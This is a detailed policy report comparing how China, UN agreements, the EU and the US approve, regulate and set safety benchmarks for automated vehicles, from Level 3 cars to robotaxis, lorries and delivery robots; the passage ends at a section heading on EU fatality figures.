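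The Commission started with parking because the technology was ready for large-scale production. UN rules on steering and braking also allowed cars with both a manual mode and valet parking to meet the normal EU requirements. The March amendment also widened the definition of valet parking from dual mode vehicles in predefined parking facilities to any vehicle with an automated parking feature that works within a defined set of conditions.

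Under those conditions, the car may not exceed 30 km/h, and in normal use the parking function may start and end only in a parking space or a designated handover area. The car must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in its path. In one test, the approval authority checks whether the car stops for the smallest person it is designed to detect, including just beyond a bend and on a ramp.

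The robotaxi and the lorry are still subject to the 1,500 limit, but the small-series scheme exempts fully automated vehicles from some of the usual requirements. For example, a dual mode vehicle's distraction warning system has to work when a person is driving, but not when the vehicle drives itself.

**Why Level 3 cars use Regulation 157**

EU law distinguishes between an "automated vehicle", in which a driver may still have to intervene, and a "fully automated vehicle", which needs no driver supervision. The Level 3 saloon is an "automated vehicle", so Regulation 2022/1426 does not apply to it. Its manufacturer instead uses UN Regulation 157, which EU law accepts.

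The limit of 1,500 does not apply to the saloon either. The Commission's 2022 list of requirements for vehicles in unlimited production already includes some for automated vehicles, such as a system that monitors whether the driver is available.

EU rules leave a gap for Level 3 systems on city streets, because Regulation 157 covers only motorway-type roads and Regulation 2022/1426 covers only vehicles that need no driver. Until the EU applies Regulation 185, the maker of a Level 3 system for cities would need a special exemption.

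The delivery robot is neither an M nor an N vehicle, so Regulation 2022/1426 does not cover it.

### The United States: every new vehicle, but not the driving system

The FMVSS apply to new cars, buses and lorries at every level of automation. They vary by vehicle type and weight, and none limits an automated system to certain roads or speeds.

State law and the manufacturer's own design set those limits instead. Hua and colleagues found that in April 2025 Mercedes-Benz was the only company offering a Level 3 car in the United States, and it had approval only in California and Nevada. Its system worked in heavy motorway traffic at up to 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), about half the top speed that Regulation 157 allows.

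The saloon and a driverless lorry with a conventional cab must meet the same US federal standards as any other new vehicle. It is harder for the robotaxi to meet them because some were written for vehicles with a steering wheel and pedals, which is why Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, sought an exemption from NHTSA. The parking function has no federal standard of its own.

The Vehicle Safety Act applies to vehicles built mainly for public streets, roads and highways. The delivery robot probably falls outside that definition because it uses the sidewalk, so states and cities would regulate it. A larger delivery vehicle that drives on the road would have to meet federal standards.

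### The five examples compared

The rules differ most on automated parking. China has left it for a later standard, while in the EU it is the only fully automated use with no limit on vehicle numbers. GB 44721-2026 covers robotaxis and lorries, and MIIT mentions no production limit in its description of the standard's scope. The EU limits both to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

The table below shows only which vehicles come within each set of rules, whether or not the rules are in force yet.

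| Example | China: GB 44721-2026 | UN Regulation 157 | UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | EU: Regulation 2022/1426 | US: FMVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 saloon | Yes | Yes, on motorway-type roads up to 130 km/h | Yes | No; uses Regulation 157 | Vehicle yes, driving system no |
| Robotaxi without a steering wheel | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in a predefined area; 1,500 per type a year | Vehicle yes, driving system no; may need an exemption |
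| Driverless lorry | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, on a predefined route or in a predefined area; 1,500 per type a year | Vehicle yes, driving system no |
| Automated parking function | No; separate draft standard, proposed for January 2028 | No | Probably | Yes, up to 30 km/h; no limit on numbers | Vehicle yes, parking system no |
| Small delivery robot | No; local rules for some types | No | No; UN experts may consider a new category | No | Probably not |

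## What legal force do the Chinese, UN and EU rules have?

From 1 July 2027, manufacturers may not sell a new Level 3 or Level 4 model in China unless it meets GB 44721-2026. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles already bind manufacturers in every member state. UN Regulation 185 will apply only in countries that have joined the agreement behind it, which China and the United States have not. GTR 26 has no effect on a manufacturer until a government writes it into national law. None of these texts gives a car permission to drive itself on a particular road.

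### China: a condition of sale

China's Standardization Law makes the standard compulsory. Nobody may produce, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory national standard, as *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* explains. A recommended standard (GB/T) is not binding on its own, but it can become binding in practice if a permit, contract or regulation relies on it. Local authorities, industry associations and companies may also write their own standards, as long as these are at least as strict as the mandatory one.

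The February 2026 draft set two dates for compliance, according to SESEC:

- New model types must comply from 1 July 2027, when their manufacturers apply for approval.
- Model types that already hold approval must comply from the 13th month after that date, which means about July 2028.

The June draft also gave approved models extra time, and the final standard kept the July 2027 start. Manufacturers should still check the 13-month figure in the final text before planning around it.

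Under the draft, a carmaker whose Level 3 model won approval in May 2027 could keep building it unchanged for about a year, while one that applied in July would have to meet the standard first. Few companies are likely to benefit from this, because the only Level 3 approvals so far came through the pilot programme, with strict conditions.

MIIT is the approval authority. Other laws, chiefly the Product Quality Law, set the penalties. Under its 2018 version, the authorities can stop production and sales of goods that fail a national safety standard, confiscate the goods and impose a fine of one to three times their value. For a thousand cars worth 200,000 yuan each, the maximum fine would be 600 million yuan. In serious cases, they can also revoke the company's business licence.

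The current Road Traffic Safety Law applies those penalties to a carmaker that has approval for a model but ships cars that do not meet national safety standards. The penalties for selling a model without approval are harsher, with confiscation and a possible fine of three to five times the value of the vehicles.

Enforcement has already become stricter. In August 2026, MIIT and three other agencies began a one-year campaign to check vehicle quality and whether production vehicles match what the agencies approved. Inspectors are also checking whether carmakers tested their automated functions adequately, whether advertising matches what the cars can do, and whether companies keep the logs investigators need.

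### Approval in China does not open every road

A car model that MIIT has approved may still be allowed to drive itself only on certain roads. The two Level 3 models it approved in December 2025 are each limited to one city. *Automated driving global code greenlit* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Changan may drive itself in a single lane at up to 50 km/h, in congestion, on specific expressways in Chongqing. The Arcfox may do so at up to 80 km/h on designated highways in Beijing.

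GB 44721-2026 covers the vehicle, while traffic law and local rules, which vary, govern its use on the road. Shanghai's measures, in force since 30 October 2026, set conditions on vehicle approval, registration and transport operation for any commercial service. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong, requires companies to have testing and demonstration experience before they run a paid pilot, and to carry insurance and publish their fares. A robotaxi company with a compliant vehicle would therefore still have to meet the rules of each city where it wanted to operate.

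A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would let any registered automated vehicle use its system within its design conditions, but the legislature has not enacted it.

### Two UN agreements with different effects

Regulation 185 and GTR 26 cover much the same subject and came out of the same negotiations, but their legal effects differ because they belong to different treaties.

Under the 1958 Agreement, countries that apply a UN regulation accept one another's approvals. If the Dutch authority approves a car's lane-keeping system under Regulation 157, Japan accepts that approval without repeating the tests. A country may also keep its own rules as an alternative, so the UN regulation is not necessarily compulsory for every manufacturer.

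This arrangement depends heavily on the authority that grants the approval. At a January 2026 meeting, Switzerland asked whether the draft of Regulation 185 also required authorities that only receive approvals to have expertise. The British representative answered that it did not, according to session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). A country with little experience of automated driving can therefore rely on another country's assessment, but it is also exposed to any mistakes in that assessment.

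Governments can opt out of individual regulations. If a government later decides to apply one, the regulation takes effect there 60 days after it notifies the UN. The United Nations lists 57 parties that apply Regulation 157, including the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Russia and Australia, although Australia does not issue type approvals itself. China, the United States and Canada are not on the list.

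The 1998 Agreement produces global technical regulations that governments can adopt into their own law, whether they approve vehicles in advance or let manufacturers certify them. It has no system of mutual approvals. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a global technical regulation does not automatically change US law, even if the US votes for it. Members may also keep or adopt stricter national rules.

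| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Text on automated driving | Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
| Vote needed to adopt it | Qualified majority | Consensus |
| Effect | Countries that apply it accept one another's approvals | Governments decide whether to adopt it into national law |
| China | Not a party | Party |
| EU | Party | Party |
| United States | Not a party | Party |

### The votes of June 2026

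China and the United States could vote only on GTR 26, because they do not belong to the 1958 Agreement. The EU could vote on both texts, and on 1 June the European Commission proposed that the EU support both.

The committee for the 1998 Agreement needed a consensus of the parties present and voting to adopt GTR 26. A single vote against would have blocked it, so neither China, the EU nor the United States voted against it. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the UN secretariat's note on the session gives the results but not how each country voted. Ma reports that, according to MIIT, all the parties took part in the vote. The US had signalled its support in January, when its representative said that the country was proud of the work.

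A government that votes for a global technical regulation must submit it promptly to its own rule-making process and try to reach a decision quickly, but it does not have to adopt the regulation.

China moved fastest, issuing GB 44721-2026 five weeks after the vote. The parts of GTR 26 that China adopted will bind manufacturers there through the Chinese standard. If the two texts differ, a company that wants to sell cars in China has to follow the Chinese one.

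The United States is much less likely to adopt the text. The law firm Sidley wrote before the vote that the country "almost certainly will not" do so, but expected the GTR to influence how US regulators think about safety evidence. NHTSA has since begun updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving.

Regulation 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027, six months after the United Nations notified governments of it, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object. The agreement has at least 57 parties, so at least 12 would have to object to block the regulation. Regulation 157 went through the same procedure and entered into force exactly six months after the UN sent out its notice on 22 July 2020.

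The January 2027 start date applies only to UN Regulation 185, although The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave it for the new UN rules in general. The text of GTR 26 has been final since June, and each country decides whether to adopt it and when it takes effect there.

### The EU: from application to sale

In the EU, one approval opens the whole market. Under Regulation 2018/858, a manufacturer goes through these steps:

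1. It applies to the approval authority of one member state. It may not apply for the same vehicle type in a second country at the same time.
2. If the vehicle passes its tests, usually at a laboratory that the authority has designated, the authority issues an EU type-approval certificate.
3. The manufacturer builds the vehicles and gives each one a certificate of conformity, which states that it matches the approved type.
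4. Dealers can then sell the vehicle, and buyers can register it, in any member state.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers approval of a robotaxi's automated driving system (ADS), but the rest of the vehicle has to meet separate rules.

Authorities continue to check vehicles after sale. If a vehicle does not comply with the rules, the manufacturer may have to fix or recall it, and the European Commission can impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

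**How UN regulations become EU law**

After a UN regulation enters into force, the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. The European Commission says publication completes the regulation's transfer into EU law, either as a requirement or as an alternative to EU rules. EU vehicle law routinely uses UN regulations. For example, the 2009 regulation on general vehicle safety replaced more than 50 EU directives with them.

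The Commission considers UN regulations binding on the EU under international law, but says only that global technical regulations (GTRs) can influence EU legislation. Regulation 185 therefore matters more to a European manufacturer than GTR 26, even though the EU backed both.

The June vote did not settle how Regulation 185 will fit with the EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles. The EU could accept it as an alternative, which would let a robotaxi maker choose between the two, or make it a requirement. The EU would probably also have to decide whether its limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year still applies, since that limit comes from EU law and not from the UN.

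**What national traffic law still decides**

An EU approval lets a manufacturer sell a car, but each member state's traffic law determines whether the person in a Level 3 car may read or watch a film, and where a driverless vehicle may operate. A 2021 German law, for example, requires a driverless vehicle to have approval for the area where it will run, in addition to technical approval.

These differences affect the design of the cars. UN experts are working on marker lamps that would show other road users when a car is driving itself. Under one proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the lamps would switch on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them, so the car would need to detect which country it was in.

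In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed on an amendment to Regulation 157 that clarifies when a lane-keeping system may be active in several territories. OICA, the international association of carmakers, had welcomed the new UN texts in March but asked for more harmonisation of the rules on using automated vehicles. Technical approval alone does not let its members sell a car with the same functions everywhere.

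### The next round of UN negotiations

The governments that negotiated the new texts, Regulation 185 and GTR 26, already plan to amend them. In November 2026, Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States asked WP.29 for a second phase of work. They proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with the first drafts due by January 2028 and the final drafts by January 2029.

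The request did not itself change either text, and GlobalAutoRegs' listings do not include WP.29's decision on it. The working party nevertheless adopted terms of reference for the second phase in September, and the expert group planned its first session under them for December in The Hague, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

At an October meeting in Sydney, experts discussed what the second phase might cover. Several proposals, in GlobalAutoRegs' summaries, concern how approval works:

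- The United Kingdom found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Two authorities could fill these gaps differently, even though other countries would have to accept both approvals.
- The UK and its approval authority suggested that a supplier might get approval for a driving system separately from the car. Several carmakers could then use the system without repeating the whole assessment. The paper warned that this could leave it unclear who is legally responsible.
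- Japan wants to examine "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting sensor data to choosing a manoeuvre. It is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, which makes crashes harder to investigate.

Some problems may be solved without an amendment. UN experts have written non-binding guidance on how to apply both texts to particular vehicles, and WP.29 may adopt the final version at its first session of 2027. Canada, France and Japan also chair a new series of workshops where governments and companies can compare how they apply the rules.

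Amendments to Regulation 185 can take effect in all the countries that apply it once another objection period ends. Amendments to GTR 26 will again depend on each government, and China would have to revise GB 44721-2026 to follow them. The Chinese and UN rules could therefore diverge even if China votes for every amendment.

### Are the UN rules "global" law?

François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, called the new GTR 26 the "first global framework to legally enable fully autonomous vehicles", according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The article also says the regulation "mandates" safety processes, testing and monitoring by manufacturers.

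The negotiations can fairly be called global because the governments behind the text represent most of the world's large car markets. They agreed on what a manufacturer should have to show, so a company that sells in several of these markets can prepare much of its safety evidence once and adapt it to each country.

UN GTR 26 does not require anything of a manufacturer until a government adopts it. UN Regulation 185 will have direct legal effect, but not in China or the United States, where many of the world's robotaxis operate. Those robotaxis were on the road before either text existed, and the EU has had its own regulation for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, so the UN rules did not make driverless vehicles legal for the first time.

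Only some countries recognise a UN approval for a Level 3 car. Once Regulation 185 is in force, an approval from one European authority should be valid in Japan and the United Kingdom, if they apply the regulation. To sell the same car in China, the manufacturer would need MIIT's approval under GB 44721-2026. In the United States, the manufacturer itself would have to certify that the car meets federal standards, which do not cover how the automated system drives.

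## What does the United States require, and what is voluntary?

US federal rules on how an automated system drives are largely voluntary, but those for the vehicle itself are not. Manufacturers must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), recall vehicles with dangerous defects and report serious crashes within five days. They do not have to show any federal agency that an automated system drives safely before they sell it. Some states require permits, and a national-security rule bars Chinese and Russian driving software regardless of how safe it is.

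### Self-certification in practice

A manufacturer certifies a vehicle by attaching a label stating that the vehicle meets every applicable FMVSS. The manufacturer decides what testing it needs to support that statement, and NHTSA normally sees the evidence only if it asks.

This can lead to disputes after the vehicle is built. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, but the company certified that the vehicle met all the standards. NHTSA opened an investigation. Zoox told the agency in a letter that it had acted "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading of the FMVSS". The dispute ended in August 2025, when NHTSA exempted the vehicles for demonstrations and Zoox withdrew its claims of compliance, according to Gullapalli (2025), in *NHTSA grants exemption to Zoox’s self-driving vehicles*.

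### Recalls for bad driving

Manufacturers must also recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the vehicles meet every FMVSS. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) classifies an ADS, including its software, as motor vehicle equipment under the Vehicle Safety Act, so a fault in how the system drives can lead to a recall.

Robotaxi companies have already had to make such recalls. Waymo, the leading US operator, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Waymo has also faced scrutiny because its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Zoox recalled its software over how its vehicles handled heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s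 Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA learns about many crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report them. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers Level 2 systems as well as automated driving systems, and applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

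| What happened | Level 3 and above | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| An airbag deployed | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Within 5 days | No report for this reason alone |
| Property damage over $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
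| Damage of $1,000 or less, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

Both deadlines start when the company receives notice of the crash, such as from a news report or a customer complaint. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts. The $1,000 threshold mainly spares companies from reporting minor bumps in which another driver hit the automated vehicle.

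A company that reports late or untruthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash.

The order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA has proposed to continue collecting reports for another three. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the extension. The order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive, so the reports alone cannot show whether one company crashes more often per mile than another.

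The reports have led to investigations. The law firm Covington (2026) describes one that NHTSA opened on 6 May 2026 into Avride, whose automated cars had crashed in Texas. After reviewing Avride's reports and video footage, the agency questioned how well the system changed lanes, responded to vehicles in or entering its lane, and handled stationary objects partly blocking its way.

### What remains voluntary

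The United States has no federal driving test or pre-sale approval for an ADS, so manufacturers choose their own safety checks. They also decide how a Level 3 car hands control back to its driver, because no federal rule covers it. Covington reports that the US delegation supported GTR 26 in June 2026. That support did not change this.

NHTSA offers guidance instead. It published its main document on automated vehicle safety in 2017, added to it in 2020 and is now updating it. The update will cover safety management systems, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash, and how vehicles should interact with police and firefighters. Manufacturers do not have to follow this guidance, whereas GB 44721-2026 makes safety management a condition of approval in China.

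The previous administration had proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP, under which companies would have accepted more federal oversight. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Industry comments suggested that few companies would take part, and safety groups doubted that a voluntary programme could be comprehensive enough.

### Why Zoox needed an exemption

Zoox's robotaxi cannot meet standards that refer to pedals, mirrors or the driver's view through the windscreen. Waymo's current cars have ordinary controls, so they need no exemption.

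NHTSA has two main kinds of exemption for vehicles like Zoox's. The one Zoox received in August 2025 allows demonstrations and research but not paid rides. The other, called Part 555 after the federal rule that governs it, allows a company to sell or commercially operate up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year for a limited time. Zoox applied for it in September 2025. The application drew more than a hundred comments. Trade associations and disability groups supported it, while organised labour criticised it.

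NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It covers parts of eight standards:

- windscreen defrosting and demisting (FMVSS 103)
- windscreen wiping and washing (104)
- lights and reflectors (108)
- rear visibility (111)
- brakes (135)
- protection from impacts inside the cabin (201)
- window glass (205)
- occupant protection in a crash (208).

Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, compared with the EU's limit of 1,500 per type. To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, told Reuters that Zoox's equipment exceeded the equivalent requirements, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving system "will operate appropriately" (Aletihad, 2026).

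NHTSA uses conditions on the exemption to address how the vehicles drive. It issues "Operational Authorizations", which set the terms on which the vehicles may run. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, explains that a company can start manufacturing and commercial service under an initial authorization and later ask to change it. NHTSA can widen the terms as the technology matures.

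Zoox must also file extra reports on crashes and on vehicles that stop inappropriately in the road. NHTSA can adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles perform, and can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems.

This gives NHTSA more control over Zoox than over Waymo. Unlike Waymo, Zoox needs the agency's permission to put its vehicles into commercial service, and that permission can depend on how they drive. Yet Waymo's cars raise much the same questions about driving.

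Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*. Other companies may follow. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA announced an interim rule that lets it extend an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption was granted. NHTSA is also reviewing Robomart's application for a low-speed vehicle with nobody on board.

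### Rewriting standards that assume a driver

NHTSA is also changing the standards themselves. In the first half of 2026 it proposed four sets of amendments for vehicles without manual controls:

| Standard | Proposed change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 102, gear selection | No need to display the gear position to a driver | 16 March |
| FMVSS 103 and 104, windscreen defrosting and wiping | Exempt vehicles without manual controls | 16 March |
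| FMVSS 110, tyre information | Allow the label on the left side of the vehicle instead of the "driver's side" | 1 April |
| FMVSS 135, brakes | No need for a hand or foot control | 26 June |

NHTSA plans further changes to the standards for controls and displays, lights, mirrors, electronic stability control, sun visors and warning labels. Morrison told Bloomberg, in an interview that Claims Journal republished, that no standard directly requires a steering wheel but some refer to one indirectly.

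The brake proposal shows what these amendments do not cover. A robotaxi without a brake pedal would still have to stop within the same distance as any other car, but the standard would not test whether the ADS brakes at the right moment, such as when a child steps into the road. NHTSA calls that a separate question about ADS performance.

NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once the rewrites are complete. The agency would then lose the chance to attach conditions to them. Unless a standard for driving is in place by then, a robotaxi without a steering wheel could go into service with less federal oversight than Zoox has now.

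### The first federal standard for driving

NHTSA has begun work on such a standard. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule that would identify "behavioral competencies", things an automated vehicle must be able to do, and set tests for them. The work is at the earliest stage, and the first formal step, a notice asking for public comment, was scheduled for October 2026.

By law, each FMVSS must be objective, so the same test should give the same result whoever carries it out. Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". That certainty is easier to achieve for a stopping distance than for driving through a busy junction, where the right action depends on what other road users do. NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it was studying simulation, trip recorders that could check a vehicle's own record of its driving,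 and tests that mix real and virtual objects.

On 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium run with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, which is related to SAE International. The consortium's experts will gather data and help develop the first performance standards for automated vehicles. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the US safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety responded that the consortium should not replace binding federal rules made through the usual public process.

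The objection is reasonable, because an industry standard does not bind anyone until a government adopts it. NHTSA says it intends to do both, and a consortium could supply test data that the agency would otherwise take years to collect. But Morrison hopes to finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, while A2SCEND will still be working in mid-2029 if it takes its full three years.

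### Two bills in Congress

Congress has been considering two bills that would make more of this mandatory. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026, and either will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

| | SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | BUILD America 250 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Any motor vehicle with a Level 3, 4 or 5 system | Commercial vehicles such as lorries and buses |
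| Agency in charge | NHTSA | Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) |
| Safety case | Required before sale; NHTSA may ask to see it | Required from the manufacturer |
| Incident reports | New national database of serious crashes | Required from operators |
| State rules | No bans on selling a system that has a safety case | FMCSA could override certain state rules |
| Last reported stage | Introduced in the House, February 2026 | Passed a House committee, May 2026 |

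The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar manufacturers from selling an automated vehicle without a safety case concluding that the system poses no unreasonable risk. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this requirement into a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS). Manufacturers would certify their own safety cases, so this would not amount to type approval.

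The safety case would have to explain how the system recognises the limits of its domain, obeys traffic law, and responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. A Level 3 system would have to give the driver enough time to take over, although the bill does not specify how many seconds. A Level 4 system would have to be able to come to a safe stop. A vehicle built only for driverless use would need a way for passengers to tell it to stop and let them out, and in return NHTSA could not require it to have a steering wheel or pedals.

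For automated vehicles, the bill would replace the Standing General Order's crash reports with slower ones, due 30 days after a crash or 10 days after the manufacturer learns of it, whichever is later. Manufacturers would also report their mileage every quarter for at least five years, which would let the public compare crash rates. The deadline for NHTSA to set up the database, 30 September 2026, has already passed.

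Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety before a House subcommittee, objected that the proposal left out Level 2. A company could avoid the new duties by selling a system as driver assistance, even if drivers treated it as automated. The bill has no counterpart to China's mandatory standard for Level 2.

The **BUILD America 250 Act** is mainly a funding bill. It would authorise $580 billion over five years for roads, bridges, public transport and railways, according to NACo (2026), the association of US county governments. It would also require a human operator on board automated school buses and automated vehicles carrying hazardous materials, even when the system drives.

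Federal truck rules already cause problems for driverless operation. For example, the driver of a broken-down truck normally has to set out warning devices on the road. In January 2026 FMCSA gave Aurora, a driverless-truck company, a temporary waiver from such warning rules, and later extended the waiver to 9 July. Aurora has asked for a five-year exemption for itself and other operators of Level 4 trucks.

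A House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act without including the SELF DRIVE Act. Eno wrote in the summer that a law on automated passenger cars was unlikely in this Congress because the parties had no settled position on jobs or on how far to override the states. A new Congress would have to introduce a new bill.

### What states add

Without a federal framework, a company's obligations depend on which states its vehicles drive in. California, one of the stricter states, requires separate Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A robotaxi company also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Zoox needs permits from both agencies to launch a paid service there, even with its federal exemption, according to InsideEVs.

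In April 2026 California updated its rules on data reporting and emergency services, and created a process for permitting automated lorries. The Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other state agencies that summer, alleging that the DMV had not properly studied the economic and human harm.

Arizona requires much less. Under a 2021 law, a company that wants to run vehicles with nobody on board must send the state a plan for how police and other emergency services should deal with them. It must also state in writing that the vehicles comply with federal standards or have an exemption, can follow traffic law, are registered and insured, and will reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. The state does not test the system's driving beforehand.

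Washington, DC, still requires a driver in every automated vehicle. A bill before its council would create permits for driverless services, limit the number of vehicles, and tax each mile they travel. Robotaxi companies generally supported the bill at a July hearing but worried about the limit and the tax.

The federal government wants to replace what it calls a "patchwork" of state rules. The SELF DRIVE Act would replace only some of them. It would stop states from banning the sale of a system that has a safety case, but leave them in charge of traffic laws, vehicle registration and insurance. California could argue that its permits govern where vehicles operate, not whether a manufacturer may sell them.

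### The ban on Chinese and Russian technology

The Commerce Department can keep an automated vehicle out of the US market for reasons unrelated to how it drives. In January 2025 it published a rule on connected vehicles, which exchange data with outside networks, as nearly all new cars do. The department was concerned that a foreign government could collect data through these vehicles or interfere with them remotely.

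The rule has three main parts:

- From model year 2027, nobody may import or sell passenger vehicles with connectivity or automated driving software from companies with certain ties to China or Russia.
- From model year 2030, a similar ban covers hardware that connects the vehicle to outside networks.
- From model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese or Russian ownership or control may not sell new connected vehicles in the United States, even if they build them there.

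The rule does not apply to heavy lorries, and the department can authorise exceptions. The hardware part covers only connectivity equipment, so the rule does not ban Chinese lidar as such.

Pony.ai, a robotaxi company with roots in China, must report its US crashes to NHTSA, but even a perfect safety record would not exempt its software from the Commerce Department's rule. That rule could also prevent a Chinese carmaker from selling a car in the United States even if the car met GB 44721-2026 and every FMVSS.

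Congress may go further. On 3 December 2026, four members from both parties and both chambers announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) cites protecting American carmakers as a reason, alongside national security. The bill is not yet law. If it becomes law, a future administration could not lift the ban just by changing a regulation.

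### Do recalls come too late?

Supporters of the US approach say it allows systems to improve faster because a company can correct its software as soon as it finds a fault, without waiting for an authority to approve the new version. Zoox told NHTSA that it could fix problems quickly and completely because it controls its whole fleet instead of selling the vehicles. Real traffic also produces situations that nobody thought to include in a test, so even an approved system will need corrections after it goes into service.

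Critics reply that a recall usually follows an incident that has already put people at risk. Their case is strongest for situations that are common on American roads, such as construction zones and stopped school buses. An approval test could have included both before Waymo carried its first paying passenger. Such a test would not guarantee good driving everywhere, but it could reveal a basic weakness before thousands of cars had it.

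The critics have the better argument on these common situations, and NHTSA's plan for competency tests suggests that the agency also sees a need for testing. Recalls are better suited to rare failures that no reasonable set of tests would find.

Recalls also depend on NHTSA hearing about a problem. Under the Standing General Order, a company does not have to report that its robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, because there was no crash. NHTSA can still investigate, but it may first learn of the incident from a school, the police or a passer-by's video.

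## How safe must an automated driving system be?

From July 2027, a new Level 3 or Level 4 system in China must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. The latest UN rules set almost the same test. The EU compares automated vehicles with manually driven ones and suggests a non-binding limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. US law forbids unreasonable risks to safety but does not specify how well an automated system must drive. Exact limits exist for only a few situations, such as another car cutting in.

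### The tests in their own words

**China.** GB 44721-2026 requires a system to be at least as safe as "a qualified and attentive human driver", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that reported MIIT's announcement. The system must also pose no unreasonable risk to the people in the vehicle or to other road users. Sidley quotes the February draft with "competent" instead of "qualified", which is probably a difference in translation.

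In September 2026, nine Chinese agencies set the higher goal of making automated vehicles substantially safer than human drivers. The goal is part of their plan for the industry up to 2030, which is summarised in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Manufacturers do not have to meet this policy goal to win approval.

**United Nations.** Regulation 157 requires a lane-keeping system to be free of unreasonable risk and to cause no collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex to UNECE's 2023 text defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a human driver, as a higher overall risk than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

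Like China's standard, Regulation 185 and GTR 26 set both requirements: the system must pose no unreasonable risk and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", in the wording of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. UN News (2026) shortened this to a "competent human driver", but omitting "careful" matters because a skilled driver can still be reckless.

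**European Union.** Regulation 2022/1426 defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses "in comparable transportation services and situations". It therefore compares a robotaxi with human-driven taxis on similar streets, and a driverless lorry with human-driven lorries.

The US Vehicle Safety Act aims to protect the public from unreasonable risk of crashes, and of death or injury in a crash. It does not define "unreasonable" or measure risk against a human driver. NHTSA applies the test to particular defects, usually after the vehicle is on the road.

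The Chinese and UN benchmark is a careful and attentive human driver. This is stricter than using the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The EU definition refers only to a manually driven vehicle, which could mean one with an average driver. However, EU rules also direct manufacturers to consider data on competent and careful driving, where such data exist, when setting their safety targets.

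### The EU's figure for deaths

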